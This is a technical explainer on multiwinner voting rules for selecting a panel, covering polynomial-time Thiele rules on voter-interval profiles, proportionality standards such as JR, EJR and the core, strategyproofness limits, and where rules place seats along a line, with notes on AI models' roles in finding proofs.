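On voter-interval profiles, the argument fails because of the seat-count row. Each candidate's supporters are consecutive in the voter order, so the ones are consecutive down each column instead of along each row. The argument would still work if this were the only change, because swapping rows and columns leaves determinants unchanged. But the seat-count row adds another 1 at the bottom of every column, so the ones in a column may no longer be consecutive.

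For example, three voters who approve {a,d}, {b,d} and {c,d} form a voter-interval profile. Their rows are 1001, 0101 and 0011, and the seat count adds the row 1111. The determinant of this table is −2, so half seats are possible again. With two seats, the panel {a,d} scores 3 points under CC, but so does giving each of the four candidates half a seat, and the software might return either.

The voter-interval half of Elkind and Lackner's conjecture stayed open for ten years. Researchers had fast methods for CC and for rules whose weights drop to zero after a fixed number of members, but not for PAV. *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (Manurangsi and Sornat, 2026) settled it with a fast method for every Thiele rule. The method also works when each voter has a different set of weights.

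Their method removes the seat-count row and instead subtracts a penalty of λ points, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, from the panel's score for each member. The program then maximises this reduced score over panels of any size. Without the seat-count row the table is totally unimodular, so for any given penalty a computer can find a best panel of whole people. Higher penalties lead to smaller panels, so the remaining task is to find a penalty that gives k members.

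In the running example, the best PAV scores for panels of one to five members are 10, 12.5, 15, 16 and 17. The table shows what is left of them after the charge:

| Panel size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best PAV score | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| At a price of 3 per seat | **7** | 6.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| At a price of 2.5 per seat | **7.5** | **7.5** | **7.5** | 6 | 4.5 |
| At a price of 2 per seat | 8 | 8.5 | **9** | 8 | 7 |

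A penalty of 2 per member gives the three-member panel {b,c,d}. If the developer wants only two members, no penalty guarantees that size. One member is better than two when the penalty is above 2.5, and three are better than two when it is below 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the best panels of sizes 1, 2 and 3 tie, and the software may return any of them.

The method finds the right penalty by repeatedly halving the search range. It starts at 6, halfway between 0 and n, and gets a panel of one, which is too small. It then tries 3, which also gives one member, followed by 1.5 and 2.25, which both give three. Next it tries 2.625, and it continues closing in on 2.5. The penalties at which the best size changes are all multiples of one known fraction, so the search can stop once the remaining range is narrow enough to contain only one of them. Penalties just above and just below 2.5 then give the panels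 {c} and {b,c,d}, one too small and one too large.

### Merging two panels

This is useful only if a panel that is too small and one that is too large can be turned into a best panel of the right size. On some profiles this is impossible. Suppose six voters approve {a}, {a,d}, {b}, {b,d}, {c} and {c,d}. The best CC scores for one, two and three members are 3, 4 and 6, so the second member adds 1 point and the third adds 2. Two members would be better than one only if the penalty per member were below 1, and better than three only if it were above 2, so no penalty makes two members the best choice.

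Manurangsi and Sornat proved that this cannot happen on voter-interval profiles. Their *concavity theorem* shows that, for any two panels of different sizes, their members can form a panel of any size in between whose score is on or above the straight line between the two panels' scores. Each extra seat therefore adds no more to the best score than the seat before it. In the running example, the seats add 10, 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1.

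The proof shows how to merge a panel of k − 1 members with one of k + 1. It starts by setting aside anyone who is on both panels and treating each remaining candidate as an interval from the candidate's first supporter to the last.

1. Put all the intervals together, sort their left ends and right ends separately, and pair the first left end with the first right end, the second with the second, and so on. For instance, if one candidate's supporters are voters 1 to 4 and another's are voters 2 and 3, the new intervals are 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Every voter is still in as many intervals as before.
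2. Deal the new intervals alternately into two groups, like cards. The intervals that contain a given voter are consecutive in the sorted order, so each voter's intervals split between the groups as evenly as possible.
3. Compare the scores. Under a Thiele rule, a voter's first approved member is worth at least as much as the second, so an even split gives the highest combined score. The two groups together therefore score at least as much as the two original panels did, and at least one group reaches the average.
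4. Turn that group back into real candidates by undoing the re-pairing one swap at a time. Each swap replaces two overlapping intervals with a long one that covers both and a short one where they overlap. If the group has both of the old intervals, it takes both new ones. If it has only one of them, it takes the long one, which contains every voter the old one did. No voter loses by this.

Anyone who sits on both original panels keeps their seat throughout. If the panels differ in size by more than two members, the method merges them into one of roughly average size, then merges that with whichever original panel's size is on the other side of k. Each round halves the gap, so a gap of 1,000 takes about ten rounds.

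In the running example, c is on both {c} and {b,c,d}, so we put c on both new panels and split b and d between them. This gives {b,c} and {c,d}, which each score 12.5, the average of 10 and 15. With a penalty of 2.5 points per member, no panel can have more than 7.5 points left, so no panel of two can score more than 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 before the penalty. Therefore {b,c} is a best panel of two.

The method still needs a general linear programming solver. Manurangsi and Sornat would like to find an algorithm that works directly with the intervals, which might also better explain why the best panel is easy to find for these profiles.

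### Gemini's part in the proof

The main ideas came from Gemini, the AI model made by Google, where Manurangsi works. Manurangsi and Sornat published their prompts and the model's responses, with the responses shortened in places, so readers can also follow the failed attempts.

The researchers first described the problem to Gemini Pro and asked for a proof that it was NP-hard. Gemini correctly answered that the problem could be solved in polynomial time, but its algorithm was wrong. The algorithm modelled panel selection as flow through a network, and a single unit of flow could pass through several non-overlapping candidates, so the panel could have more than k members. When the researchers pointed this out, Gemini immediately suggested adding a penalty for each seat, which is essentially the approach they eventually used.

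That approach needed a proof of concavity, which Gemini Pro repeatedly failed to give. Its first proof relied on the faulty network. Its next one assumed that the table of coefficients stays totally unimodular when one adds the seat count, which is true on candidate-interval profiles but not on voter-interval ones. The researchers replied with the four-by-four table from the example above, and Gemini went back to a network argument that was also wrong.

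The researchers then restated the concavity claim as a self-contained problem about intervals, without mentioning the earlier attempts, and gave it to Gemini Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer. Its first response contained a correct proof, with the four steps described above. The researchers had asked only about panels of k − 1 and k + 1 members, and the response didn't deal with candidates who are on both panels and might have ended up with two seats. Manurangsi and Sornat added the missing case, extended the proof to panels of any two sizes and checked the whole argument.

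### When the ballots do not quite fit a line

A computer can find the line, if there is one, without much extra work. According to Sornat and colleagues, this takes O(nm) time for approval ballots, and also for single-peaked rankings if at least one voter ranks all the candidates without ties. If every ranking contains ties, the known method takes O(nm²) time, which cancels out the gain from their faster CC algorithm.

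A bigger problem is that one unusual ballot can make a valid line impossible. If a single extra voter in the running example approved {b,d}, then b, c and d would each have to be next to the other two, which can't happen on a line. Betzler and colleagues mention the same weakness, which can arise from one voter's honest mistake or a second issue that matters to a few people.

The best panel can still be found quickly if the ballots fit a line once a few candidates are left out. In the example just given, c is the only such candidate. The computer can solve the problem twice, once assuming c gets a seat and once assuming c doesn't, and keep the better panel. With d such candidates there are 2^d cases, so ten require about a thousand runs and forty about a trillion. Sornat and colleagues extended this approach from CC to all Thiele rules. They needed a version of Peters's program that gives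 voters different weights, because once c has a seat, a voter who approves c gains only half a point from a second approved member. They also showed that, under a standard hypothesis in complexity theory, no method for CC can replace the 2 in 2^d with a smaller number.

Someone still has to identify the candidates who don't fit on the line. Sornat and colleagues suggest new politicians as an example, since voters may not yet know how to place them. If all voters give complete rankings, the smallest set of candidates to leave out can be found in polynomial time. For approval ballots, even finding a set within a factor of 2.72 of the smallest size is NP-hard, including when no voter approves more than two candidates.

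Sornat and colleagues report that all Thiele rules can still be computed in polynomial time when the candidates form a circle instead of a line, but that CC is NP-hard when they form a tree, even with Borda points. CC is also NP-hard when opinions vary along two independent dimensions. Suppose voters and candidates are points on a map, and each voter approves all candidates within one kilometre. Then k members can represent everybody exactly when k discs of one-kilometre radius, centred on candidates, can cover all the voters, and deciding whether they can is a well-known NP-hard problem.

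If the ballots are far from any line and the software takes too long to find the best panel, a developer can settle for a good one. The simplest way is to fill the seats one at a time, always adding the candidate who raises the score most, as in Thiele's sequential version of PAV. Under every Thiele rule, a 20-seat panel chosen by this *greedy* method gets at least 64 per cent of the best score. At each step, adding all k members of the best panel would close the gap between the current score and the best score. A candidate never adds more to a larger panel than to a smaller one, so at least one of the k would close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After all 20 seats are filled, the remaining gap is therefore at most 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, of the best score. For larger panels the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

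For approval CC, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than this limit on all profiles unless P = NP. Sornat and colleagues note that PAV and many other Thiele rules have similar limits, whose values depend on the rule's weights.

The greedy method finds a best panel for the running example under both rules, but it can fail even when opinions lie on a line. In the earlier example where x wins a single seat but {y,z} is the best panel of two, the greedy method seats x first and can't remove x later, so its panel scores below the best under both rules. Betzler and colleagues rule out such approximate methods for political elections because a losing candidate could demand that officials try another one that might find a better panel. A volunteer who narrowly misses a seat on a panel that shapes an AI model could make the same complaint, so a developer who uses an approximate method should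 publish it before the vote.

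## What proportional representation guarantees, and to whom

A volunteer could also complain that the panel ignores a whole group. To judge that complaint, a developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on how any voting rule awards points. The usual standards start from the quota of n/k voters per seat, so a group of twice that size has a claim to two seats. They differ in how much a group must agree before its claim counts, and in what satisfies the claim.

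### Justified representation

In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed a minimal standard called *justified representation* (JR). A panel fails JR if there is a group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate, but none of them approves anyone on the panel.

In the running example, the quota is four. The panel {a,b,e} fails JR because the five voters who approve {c,d} have nobody on it. The panel {a,b,d} passes. It leaves out the voter who approves only e, but one voter is fewer than the quota.

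Approval voting can fail justified representation (JR) with three or more seats, since the largest bloc can win them all. The Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC), Monroe's rule and proportional approval voting (PAV) always satisfy it. CC picks the panel that gives the most voters at least one member they approve. Suppose there are n voters and k seats, and at least n/k voters all approve a candidate x but approve nobody on the panel CC picks. At most n − n/k voters remain, so at least one of the k members is the only approved member for fewer than n/k voters. Replacing that member with x would increase the number of voters with an approved member, so CC could not have picked the original panel.

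The greedy shortcut from the previous section also satisfies JR when it uses CC's weights. With PAV's weights, the guarantee holds only up to five seats. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 1,199 voters and ten seats in which greedy PAV elects no candidate approved by any of a group of 120 voters, although they all approve the same candidate and exceed the quota of 119.9.

JR requires only one person in each such group to have an approved member on the panel, because sometimes no panel can satisfy everyone in every group. Suppose six voters approve {w}, {x}, {w,x}, {y}, {z} and {y,z}, and there are three seats. The quota is two, and every voter belongs to a pair that shares a candidate. The four voters who approve only one candidate each approve a different one, so satisfying them all would take four seats.

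### Extended justified representation

JR guarantees a large group no more than a small one. Suppose 98 out of 100 voters approve x and y, one approves only v and one approves only w. With three seats, {v,w,x} satisfies JR, and it is also an optimal panel under CC because every voter approves at least one member. But the 98 voters get only one seat, although they make up almost three quotas.

*Extended justified representation* (EJR) gives larger groups a stronger guarantee. If a group of at least ℓ quotas agrees on at least ℓ candidates, at least one voter in the group must approve at least ℓ panel members. Here the 98 voters agree on two candidates, so {v,w,x} fails and {v,x,y} passes. CC therefore satisfies JR but not EJR.

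Monroe's rule has the same limitation, as *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) also notes. Aziz and colleagues show this with eight voters and four seats. The first four voters each approve a single candidate, v, w, x and y respectively. The other four approve {v,p,q}, {w,p,q}, {x,p,q} and {y,p,q}. Monroe's rule seats v, w, x and y, and each represents two voters who approve them. But the last four voters make up two quotas and all approve both p and q, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve two members. Any panel that meets this requirement leaves at least one of the first four voters without a member they approve. EJR can therefore conflict with giving every voter a member they approve. It can also conflict with connecting as many voters as possible through shared members, which a later section discusses.

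PAV satisfies EJR. The proof begins by supposing that a group of ℓ quotas deserves ℓ members, but each voter in it approves at most ℓ − 1 of the panel's members. Then some candidate x whom they all approve has no seat.

1. Add x to the panel. Each voter in the group gains at least 1/ℓ of a point, so the score rises by at least ℓ × n/k × 1/ℓ, which is n/k.
2. The panel now has one member too many. A voter with j approved members would lose 1/j if any one of them left, so these possible losses add up to 1 per voter and at most n overall. One of the k + 1 members therefore costs at most n/(k+1) to remove.
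3. Remove that member. Since n/(k+1) is less than n/k, the swap has raised the score, and the original panel wasn't the best one.

This argument only requires the group to share one unseated candidate, rather than agree on ℓ candidates. The resulting standard, *EJR+*, is stronger than EJR and easier to check. Checking EJR is computationally hard, but checking EJR+ only requires counting, for each unseated candidate and each ℓ, the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ panel members. The panel fails if any count reaches ℓ quotas. In the running example, {a,b,d} passes EJR because no eight voters agree on two candidates, but it fails EJR+ because ten voters approve c and each of them approves only one panel member.

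The *method of equal shares* also satisfies EJR+ (Baychkov, 2026, *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*). Several cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands use it to decide which public projects to fund. Each voter starts with one unit of money, and a seat costs n/k units. In each round, a candidate is eligible if their supporters together have enough money left to buy a seat. Supporters split the price as evenly as their remaining budgets allow, and the seat goes to the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is smallest.

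In the running example, a seat costs 4. The ten supporters of c pay 0.4 each and keep 0.6. The five supporters of b then have 3 units in total, as do the supporters of d. This is less than the price of a seat, so the method stops with two seats empty. Filling them with the most popular remaining candidates gives {b,c,d}, while choosing those who cover the most unrepresented voters gives {a,c,e}. Baychkov also studies a version of PAV with a fixed penalty of n/k points per member. It stops at c too, because b or d would add only 2.5 points, less than the penalty of 4.

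### The core

The *core* also protects groups whose members want different candidates but could agree on a compromise set, which EJR and EJR+ do not cover. A group of ℓ quotas may propose any ℓ candidates, and a panel is in the core if no group can propose a set that all its members prefer to the whole panel. On approval ballots, a voter prefers whichever set contains more candidates they approve. Every core panel satisfies EJR, because if a panel violated EJR for some group, all its members would prefer the ℓ candidates they jointly approve and could propose them.

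A panel can satisfy EJR without being in the core. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, 20 voters fill ten seats, so the quota is two. Three voters approve {x,y}, three approve {x,z}, and the other fourteen all approve the same nine other candidates. PAV elects x and all nine others. This panel satisfies EJR because the first six voters agree only on x. But those six voters make up three quotas, enough for three seats, and {x,y,z} would give each of them two approved members instead of one, so the panel is not in the core. A panel of x, y, z and seven of the nine is in the core.

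These ballots fit a line, with y, x and z at one end and the other nine candidates after them, so PAV can choose a panel outside the core even when opinions are one-dimensional. Pierczyński and Skowron make the same point with an eight-seat example, but it doesn't work because two of its three voters propose six candidates when their share is only 5⅓ seats.

PAV's failure is limited, though. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) reports that no group can use its share of seats to give every member more than twice as many approved candidates as a PAV panel does.

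### When the centre loses out

Voters in the middle, as well as minorities at the edges, can have a claim to proportional representation. In the earlier example, four voters on a line have the rankings bacde, cbdae, cdbea and decba. With two seats, each member represents two voters under Monroe's rule. The panel {b,d} gives the outer voters their first choice and the middle voters their second, which is the best total available. But the two middle voters are a full quota, enough for one seat, and both rank c first. They could use that seat for c, so {b,d} is not in the core.

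This objection depends on how voters compare panels. Pierczyński and Skowron assume that a voter first checks which panel contains their favourite, then looks at their second choice if that doesn't settle it, and so on. If the middle voters added up Borda points instead, {b,d} would give them 3 + 2 = 5 and c alone would give them 4, so they would have no objection.

The *single transferable vote* (STV), which several countries use for elections, can treat the centre worse. In the version here, any candidate with enough first choices wins a seat, and that many of their voters drop out. If nobody has enough, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and those votes pass to the next choice. Pierczyński and Skowron give an example with 60 voters and two seats, where a candidate needs 21 votes:

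| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 18 | abcde |
| 7 | bcdea |
| 5 | cdeba |
| 16 | decba |
| 14 | edcba |

Candidate c has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its five votes pass to d, who reaches 21 and wins a seat. Next b drops out. Because c is out and d already has a seat, b's seven votes pass to e, who also reaches 21. The panel is {d,e}.

The 30 voters in the first three rows are half the electorate and deserve one of the two seats. The paper names e as the candidate they would propose, but this must be a slip, because e is already on the panel. The right candidate is c, whom all 30 rank above both d and e. No other candidate would work, because the third group ranks b below d and e, and only the first group ranks a above d and e. STV eliminated c before counting this support, because only five voters ranked c first.

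### Core panels on a line

Pierczyński and Skowron found a fast method that always gives a core panel for single-peaked or single-crossing rankings, and for all the interval approval profiles up to linearly consistent ones. It has two phases:

1. Go through the voters in order. Each has k/n of a seat to give and gives it to their favourite among the candidates who don't yet have a full seat. If an approval voter has several such favourites, the first one on the line gets it.
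2. Seat every candidate who has a full seat, and remove the voters who contributed to it. Divide the remaining voters, in order, into blocks of n/k. For each block, seat the candidate whom its first voter supported.

Each of the four voters above has half a seat to give. The first voter gives it to b, the middle two give theirs to c, and the last gives it to d. Now c has a full seat, and the middle voters drop out. The outer voters form a single block, whose first voter supported b, so the panel is {b,c}. Going through the voters in the opposite order gives {c,d}. Both panels are in the core.

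The first phase produces a panel with fractional seats that no group can improve on for all its members, even by proposing fractions of its own. The second phase rounds these fractions. Rankings need a different proof, but for approval ballots Pierczyński and Skowron prove that each voter loses less than one approved member in the rounding. Anyone who objects to the final panel would gain at least one approved member from the alternative, so they would also prefer the alternative to the fractional panel. No group can achieve that for all its members.

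### Does a core panel always exist?

Outside these special cases, nobody knew for about a decade whether every approval profile has a core panel. The best general result covered only three seats until Peters proved in 2025 that every PAV panel of up to seven members is in the core. With eight seats, at least one of the panels tied for the best PAV score is in the core. The proof adds up the changes in PAV score from every swap of a panel member for a candidate in a proposed alternative. If a large enough group preferred the alternative, this sum would be positive, so some swap would raise the score, which is impossible because PAV picks a panel with the highest score. A computer checks the few combinations of numbers that can arise. The method of equal shares can fail the core with seven seats, so this result is a good argument for using PAV to choose a small panel.

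In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved that a core panel exists whenever the voters cast at most seven different ballots (*Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*). In September, they proved that every approval profile has a core panel and that a computer can find one in polynomial time (*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*).

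Their proof attaches payments to a panel. Each voter has one unit of money, pays some of it to approved panel members, and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must meet four conditions:

- **P1:** Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- **P2:** A voter's reserve is at least as large as their payment to any one member.
- **P3:** The supporters of each unseated candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.
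- **P4:** No panel member receives more than n/k.

If such payments exist, the panel is in the core. To see why, suppose a group of objectors wants a different set of ℓ candidates. Let each objector pay the same as before to any current members in the set, and pay their full reserve to each new candidate they approve. Each objector gains more approved candidates than they lose, so they can match every lost member with a new candidate and have at least one new candidate left over. By P2, the payments to the matched candidates at least replace the lost ones, and the extra candidate receives the reserve, so each objector pays at least 1 in total. But by P3 and P4, the ℓ candidates receive less than ℓ quotas in total, so the group is smaller than ℓ quotas and can't claim ℓ seats.

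PAV almost provides these payments. Suppose each voter splits the unit evenly, so that a voter with u approved members pays 1/(u+1) to each and keeps 1/(u+1). Adding a candidate to the panel would raise the PAV score by exactly what that candidate's supporters have in reserve, so the swap argument for EJR also proves P3. However, P4 can fail. In the ten-seat example, the six voters who approve x pay 1/2 each, which gives x 3 units when the limit is 2. If they pay only 2 units in total, they keep at least 4, so the supporters of y or those of z have at least 2 in reserve, which violates P3.

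The *harmonic entropy rule* chooses the panel and the payments together. It requires P1, P2 and P4, and favours payments that are as even as these conditions allow. An even split earns the same points as under PAV. The rule scores an uneven split by cutting the largest shares down to a common level to make a new share, and repeating this until all shares are equal. It then takes the points the final even split would earn and subtracts the size of the largest share before each step. For example, a voter who keeps 2/3 and pays 1/3 needs one step to reach three equal shares. Those would earn 1 + 1/2 points, so the voter's score is 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6.

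In the ten-seat example, the two rules give these scores:

| Panel | PAV | Harmonic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| x and all nine others | **45.61** | 44.61 |
| x, y and eight others | 45.55 | 45.20 |
| x, y, z and seven others | 45.30 | **45.30** |

The rule picks the core panel. In general, if a panel with its best payments violates P3, adding the candidate for which P3 fails raises the score by at least n/k. Removing some member of the enlarged panel then lowers the score by at most n/(k+1), just as under PAV. This swap raises the score overall, so the best panel must satisfy P3 as well.

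Finding the best panel under this rule is NP-hard, but the proof requires only a panel that no single swap improves by much. One can find such a panel by starting with any panel and swapping members until no swap makes a large enough improvement. For 20 seats, this takes at most about 3,000 swaps, however many voters there are. The method runs in polynomial time, but each comparison requires solving a linear program. With 1,000 voters, the version in the proof has on the order of 300 million unknowns, which may still be too large for a developer to run on a laptop.

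OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, who had initially asked for an approximate result. Their project also includes a check of the existence theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

The table shows what each rule guarantees on approval ballots:

| Rule | JR | EJR | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Yes | No | No |
| Monroe | Yes | No | No |
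| Equal shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| PAV | Yes | Yes | Up to 7 seats |
| Harmonic entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of this carries over to rankings in general, where the core can be empty. Suppose six voters have the rankings abcdef, bcaefd, cabfde, defabc, efdbca and fdecab, and there are three seats, so the quota is two voters. Any panel has at most one member from {a,b,c} or at most one from {d,e,f}. If a is the only member from the first trio, the second and third voters both prefer c to everyone on the panel, and together they deserve a seat. The same happens with any other member, because each trio forms a majority cycle. Pierczyński and Skowron built a 600-voter profile from similar cycles in which every voter's first choice is one of the same two candidates, so limiting first choices in this way doesn't guarantee a core panel.

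### The running example again

The panel {b,c,d} is in the core. The ten voters in the middle already have both their approved candidates on it, so only the two voters at the ends could gain from a different panel, and they are fewer than the quota of four.

On the panel {a,c,e}, each voter in the middle has one approved member. Two candidates could give two approved members to either the five voters who approve {b,c} or the five who approve {c,d}, but not to both groups, and a claim to two seats requires eight voters. The three candidates {b,c,d} would give all ten voters two approved members, but a claim to three seats requires all twelve. So {a,c,e} is also in the core.

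Eight of the ten possible panels are, and the two exceptions, {a,b,e} and {a,d,e}, already fail JR. The two-phase method for a line returns {a,b,c}, or {c,d,e} if it starts from the other end, and each of these gives a whole seat to a single voter's choice. The stronger payment conditions don't decide between {b,c,d} and {a,c,e} either. On {b,c,d}, equal payments meet all four conditions. On {a,c,e}, the ten middle voters can each pay 0.4 for c and keep 0.6, which leaves b's supporters with a total of 3 units and d's supporters with the same, below the quota.

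The core therefore rules out some clearly unfair panels, but a developer can't use it to choose between a second member for the middle and a first member for each end.

### Honest ballots

These guarantees concern the ballots voters submit, which may not be honest. Suppose three voters approve {w,x,y}, two approve {w,x,z}, and there are three seats. PAV chooses {w,x,y}. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only z, PAV chooses {w,x,z}, and that voter really approves all three. The voter can safely leave out w and x because the other voters' approvals are enough to elect them.

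Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that no proportional rule can fully prevent this. The theorem covers three or more seats, more candidates than seats, and any number of voters that is a multiple of k. It asks for very little:

- If the voters form separate blocs and a full quota approves only one candidate, that candidate gets a seat.
- No voter can gain an approved member, while keeping those they already have, by leaving approved candidates off the ballot.
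- Candidates whom nobody approves don't get seats if there are enough others.

Approval voting meets the second condition but not the first, and PAV does the reverse.

Peters found the key case, with three voters, three seats and four candidates, by having a computer search for a rule that meets the conditions. The proof is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose the ballots are {w,x}, {y} and {z}. Then y and z must get seats, and we can assume that w gets the third. If the second voter now approves {w,y} instead, the panel must stay the same, because otherwise this voter could gain by leaving out w. Suppose the first voter then approves only x. This voter and the third are each a full quota, so x and z get seats. The last seat must go to y, because if it went to w, the first voter would have gained by leaving out w. Similar steps lead through 14 profiles and end by contradicting the assumption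 that w gets the third seat in the first profile.

Peters's result contrasts with the median rule for a single seat, where single-peaked preferences remove the incentive to lie. Each of the 14 profiles in the proof fits some line, so requiring candidate-interval ballots isn't enough to avoid the problem. But no single line fits all of them, because w would need to be next to all three of x, y and z. The proof therefore leaves open whether a proportional rule could be safe from this kind of manipulation if all ballots had to fit one line fixed in advance.

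Pierczyński and Skowron asked for a natural rule that satisfies the strongest proportionality standards on every profile and also gives core panels when opinions lie on a line. The harmonic entropy rule does this for approval ballots, but the question is still open for rankings.

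## Where each rule seats its members along the line

Panels in the core can have seats in very different places along the line. In the running example, the core contains both {b,c,d} and {a,c,e}. A developer who worries that a panel will be more polarised than the public needs to know where each rule tends to place seats.

A panel's positions can be polarised in two ways, and either can occur without the other. A panel has *overfilled ends* if the outer stretches of the line hold a larger share of the seats than of the voters. On {a,c,e}, the ends have two-thirds of the seats but a sixth of the voters, although the panel also has a member in the middle. A panel has an *empty centre* if none of its members comes from a middle stretch where many voters are. The Monroe panel {b,d} from the previous section has an empty centre because it leaves out the central candidate, but it has nobody from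 the ends.

Both definitions compare the panel with the voters, so a panel that mirrors a polarised public isn't polarised in either sense. For example, if 45 per cent of the public are near each end and 10 per cent are in between, a panel of 20 with nine members from each end and two from the middle only reflects the public's own division. The next section introduces two measures, PAIRS and CONS, which separately assess whether the members connect voters from different camps.

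### How Chamberlin–Courant spaces its members

The rules are easiest to compare for large panels, using *seat density*, the share of the panel that sits in a given stretch of the line. We assume that CC scores each voter by the distance to the nearest member, and that suitable candidates are available everywhere. The following calculation is our own, but its result agrees with a known theorem.

In this model, the line is divided into blocs, and the voters in each bloc are spread evenly. A given bloc has a share p of the voters, a width w and j evenly spaced panel members.

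1. Neighbouring members are w/j apart. A voter's distance to the nearest member is between 0 and half of that gap, so the average is a quarter of it, or w/4j.
2. The bloc therefore adds pw/4j to the total distance. One more member would reduce this by about pw/4j².
3. On the best panel, moving a seat from one bloc to another can't help, so pw/j² must be about the same in every bloc. This means that j is proportional to the square root of pw.

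With blocs of equal width, a bloc with four times as many voters gets only twice as many seats. If we make the blocs narrower and narrower, seat density follows the square root of population density.

Suppose 10 per cent of the public are in the left third of the line, 80 per cent in the middle third and 10 per cent in the right third. CC then gives the three blocs about 21, 59 and 21 per cent of the seats. If the public splits 45, 10 and 45 instead, they get about 40, 19 and 40 per cent. CC therefore over-represents thinly populated parts of the line, which are the ends in the first example and the centre in the second.

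Mathematicians call this problem *optimal quantization*, which means approximating a distribution by a small number of points. Electrical engineers have studied it since the 1940s to compress analog signals. Quattrocchi's *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) gives the example of choosing where in a city to build schools. The central result is Zador's theorem, which describes how fast the error shrinks as the number of points grows. *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) attributes the theorem's general form to Graf and Luschgy's work of 2000.

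A companion result, stated in Sagna's (2007) *Universal L^s-rate-optimality of L^r-optimal quantizers by dilatation and contraction*, gives the positions of the points. If the points are chosen to minimise distance to the power r in d dimensions, their density approaches the population density to the power d/(d+r). On a line with plain distance, d and r are both 1, so the power is 1/2, as in our calculation.

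The theorem also covers other ways of scoring voters. If a representative who is twice as far away is four times as bad, the power falls to 1/3. If only the worst-represented voter counts, as in the version of CC that Betzler and colleagues studied, the members are evenly spaced and population density doesn't matter at all. The table gives each bloc's percentage of the seats:

| What CC minimises | Public split 10, 80, 10 | Public split 45, 10, 45 |
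|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 21, 59, 21 | 40, 19, 40 |
| Total squared distance | 25, 50, 25 | 38, 23, 38 |
| The largest distance | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |

Adding a second dimension has the opposite effect. With plain distance, the power rises to 2/3, so three blocs of equal area with 10, 80 and 10 per cent of the voters get about 17, 67 and 17 per cent of the seats.

These percentages can mislead for very small panels. With three seats and a public split 10%, 80% and 10%, total distance is lowest when all three members are in the middle bloc, with the outer two just inside its borders. Those two are then the nearest members for much of the centre as well as for everyone at the ends. The ends get more than their share of seats only as the panel grows.

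Under *degressive proportionality*, small groups get more than their share of the seats. *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality* (Jaworski and Skowron, 2022) gives the European Parliament as the best-known example. The paper studies a different family of rules and finds that degressive rules guarantee a small group less than proportional rules do, because there may be many even smaller groups that the rule favours more. The same is true of CC. A bloc with 10 per cent of the voters gets 21 per cent of the seats in the first example above, but it would get only about 3 per cent if the other voters formed 90 blocs of 1 per cent each, all equally wide.

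### Borda points and equal constituencies

The Borda points that Chamberlin and Courant used give a different result, because a voter's score falls by one point for each candidate they prefer to their best panel member. Where candidates are crowded together on the line, voters lose more points for the same gap between members, because the gap contains more candidates.

Let c be the same bloc's share of the m candidates. A voter whose nearest member is w/4j away prefers to that member all the candidates within that distance on either side, a stretch of length w/2j that contains cm/2j candidates on average. The bloc's total loss is therefore proportional to pc/j, and by the same reasoning as before, j must be proportional to the square root of pc.

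If the candidates come from the same population as the voters, c equals p and the bloc's seats are proportional to p. A public split 10, 80 and 10 gets a panel split the same way. The bloc's width is no longer in the formula, so the result doesn't depend on distances. A similar argument works in two dimensions.

Monroe's rule gives a proportional panel even if it scores voters by distance. On a line, the best assignment gives the leftmost n/k voters to the leftmost member, the next n/k to the next member, and so on. Each member sits at the median of their block of voters. With 20 seats, each block has 5 per cent of the voters, so the public split 10, 80 and 10 per cent gets two, sixteen and two members, and the public split 45, 10 and 45 per cent gets nine, two and nine. Quattrocchi argues informally for the same conclusion in any number of dimensions, since points that must each stand for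 an equal share of the population should be distributed as the population is.

### How wide approval ballots can empty the centre

PAV is proportional when voters form separate blocs. It is also proportional on a line where voters approve only people close to them, provided the panel is large enough for each voter to approve several members. Suppose every voter approves everyone within a distance ρ, and a bloc with a share p of the public has width w and j panel members. A new member in the bloc is approved by a share 2ρ/w of its voters, each of whom already approves about 2ρj/w members. The new member adds about p × (2ρ/w) ÷ (2ρj/w) = p/j to the PAV score per voter in the public, so j is proportional to p in the best panel.

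PAV can leave the centre empty if voters approve people over a wider range. Suppose the public is spread evenly along the line, and each voter approves everyone within a quarter of the line's length of their own position. Then the best PAV panel has half its members a quarter of the way along the line and the other half three-quarters of the way along.

No candidate can have the support of more than half the public, so the average voter approves at most half of the panel. Because each further approved member is worth less to a voter, the highest conceivable score comes from every voter approving exactly half. Only the panel with two clumps achieves this, because voters at the left end can approve half of the panel only if half of its members are in the first quarter of the line, and any member short of the quarter mark has the support of less than half the public.

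With 20 seats, every voter, including those in the middle, approves ten members of the PAV panel. On an evenly spaced panel, voters in the middle would also approve ten, but voters at the ends would approve only five. PAV therefore leaves the centre empty, which gives voters at the ends as many approved members as everyone else without reducing the number for voters in the middle. A developer may still object that no one on the panel has a middling view, but approval ballots this wide don't show that any voter would mind.

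The gap closes as ballots get either narrower or wider. If voters approve a tenth of the line on either side of their own position, the seats fall into five equal clumps, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the way along. As ballots get wider, the two clumps move towards each other and meet in the middle once voters approve half of the line on either side.

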